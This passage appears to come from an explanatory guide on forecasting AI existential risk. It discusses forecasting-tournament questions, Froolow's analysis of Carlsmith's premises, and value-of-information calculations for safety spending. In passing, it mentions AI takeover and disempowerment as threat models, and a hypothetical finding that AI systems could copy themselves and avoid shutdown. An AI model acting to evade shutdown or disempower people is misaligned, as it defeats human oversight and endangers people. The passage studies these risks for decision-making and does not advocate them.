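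The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated them, and the researchers compared 13 of them with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

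The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The second-best, which scored 3.6%, was about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best platform question scored 0.3%.

The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because platform users choose questions that interest them rather than ones that would change their view of extinction risk. There were also few raters, and they were fairly sceptical about AI risk and often worked quickly. Still, the result suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is worth answering. Experts cared more than platform users about alignment and concrete harms, and a larger share of the platforms' questions were about faster AI progress.

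### What has happened to the forecasts since

Most of the short-term questions don't resolve until 2030, and some of the answers, even surprising ones, may barely change the participants' forecasts of catastrophe. In 2023 the median worried participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the famous mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. Yet the worried group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' forecasts barely differed between the two cases.

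According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred. This is a good reason to trust them less on how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about whether very capable AI would cause a catastrophe, which is where the two groups in the collaboration disagreed most.

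The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if the group turns out to be right about 2030. It is also unclear whether people will change their minds as much as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions resolve. Doing so would test the scores, which all depend on those predictions.

### Which premise separates safe worlds from dangerous ones

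In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow argues that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, but gives two answers about which premise would best indicate this. In the summary and conclusions, Froolow says the best early sign is whether alignment turns out to be easy, but in the results section it is whether people could contain a misaligned system, which corresponds to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise.

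Froolow sorted the simulated runs into safe ones, with a risk below 3%, and dangerous ones, with a risk above 35%, and plotted the answers used in each. An answer of 20% on alignment difficulty was common in the safe runs and almost never appeared in the dangerous ones. An answer below about 50% on disempowerment was also a strong sign of a safe run. Froolow did not calculate a score for each premise, and warned that the graphs were "horrifically easy to misinterpret", partly because the numbers of safe and dangerous runs differed. The graphs don't show which of the two premises is better to investigate.

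The pattern in the graphs also follows partly from the arithmetic. Each run's risk is the product of its answers, so one very low answer makes the whole risk low. A premise will therefore separate high-risk runs from low-risk ones well if respondents often gave it very low answers, whether or not any research could show that those answers were right.

Froolow's other reason for focusing on containment was that experts worried about it more. Self-described experts put disempowerment at 75.9% on average, compared with 57.0% for all respondents. Froolow thought this explained almost all of the difference in their overall estimates. On a log scale it explains 62%, and another 22% comes from the question about people deliberately giving an AI a catastrophic task. Containment may therefore be a good topic for experts and others to debate, but a premise that explains a disagreement doesn't necessarily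 matter to a decision.

A premise can perfectly predict whether the risk is above or below a threshold and still have no information value. In the example with the $350 billion safeguard, the risk is always above 5% if alignment difficulty is 80%, and always below 5% if it is 30%. But the government's decision depends on whether the expected risk is above 3.5%, and it is in both cases, so learning about alignment difficulty wouldn't change the decision.

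Froolow connects the question to a decision, noting that the information could save trillions of dollars on unneeded safety infrastructure. That figure is the saving if the research finds that the risk is low, so we have to subtract the good the infrastructure would still have done, then multiply by the chance of that finding. If a project costs $1 trillion, would still do $400 billion of good in a low-risk world, and the research has a 10% chance of finding that the risk is low, the information is worth 10% of $600 billion, or $60 billion. This assumes that the government would otherwise build the project.

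### Answers that arrive too late

Information has no value for a decision that must be made before it arrives. The highest-scoring question in the worried group, at 8.9% of the maximum, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The question's deadline was 2070, so the answer could come too late for decisions made before then.

The loss from waiting for an answer can also exceed the answer's value. In the safeguard example, learning about disempowerment is worth $19 billion. If waiting for the study would lose more than about 4% of the safeguard's benefits, the government should buy the safeguard now. If the government can cancel the safeguard later, it can start without waiting and still use the answer.

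Researchers may never fully resolve some premises in advance. They can test whether people can contain today's AI systems, but a conclusive test of Carlsmith's disempowerment premise would need a system that could take over and was trying to. No experiment would settle the ethical part of the catastrophe premise. Indirect evidence can still be valuable if it is strong enough to change a decision.

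### Evidence that changes several premises

The safeguard example also assumed that learning about one premise wouldn't change the estimate of the other. Suppose instead that disempowerment averages 35% if alignment difficulty turns out to be 30%, and 60% if it turns out to be 80%. The overall average for disempowerment is still 40%. But finding that alignment difficulty is 30% now lowers the risk to 3.4%, just below the threshold, so learning about alignment difficulty is worth about $10 billion instead of nothing.

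One piece of evidence can also push different premises in opposite directions. If METR found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, some worried participants would raise their estimates because dangerous AI would seem closer. Others would lower them, because the finding would show that evaluations work and might prompt governments to act. In Carlsmith's model, evidence that raised alignment difficulty from 40% to 50% and lowered disempowerment from 40% to 32% would leave the total at 5.1%. An analyst who updated only alignment difficulty would get 6.4%.

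Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would respond if several of the events happened together, so nobody can add up the scores to find out how much they would learn from the whole list. The answers are also a poor guide to what a policy would achieve. A forecaster might become more worried after the United States passed strict AI rules because she took them as a sign that something alarming had happened, even if she thought the rules themselves made people safer.
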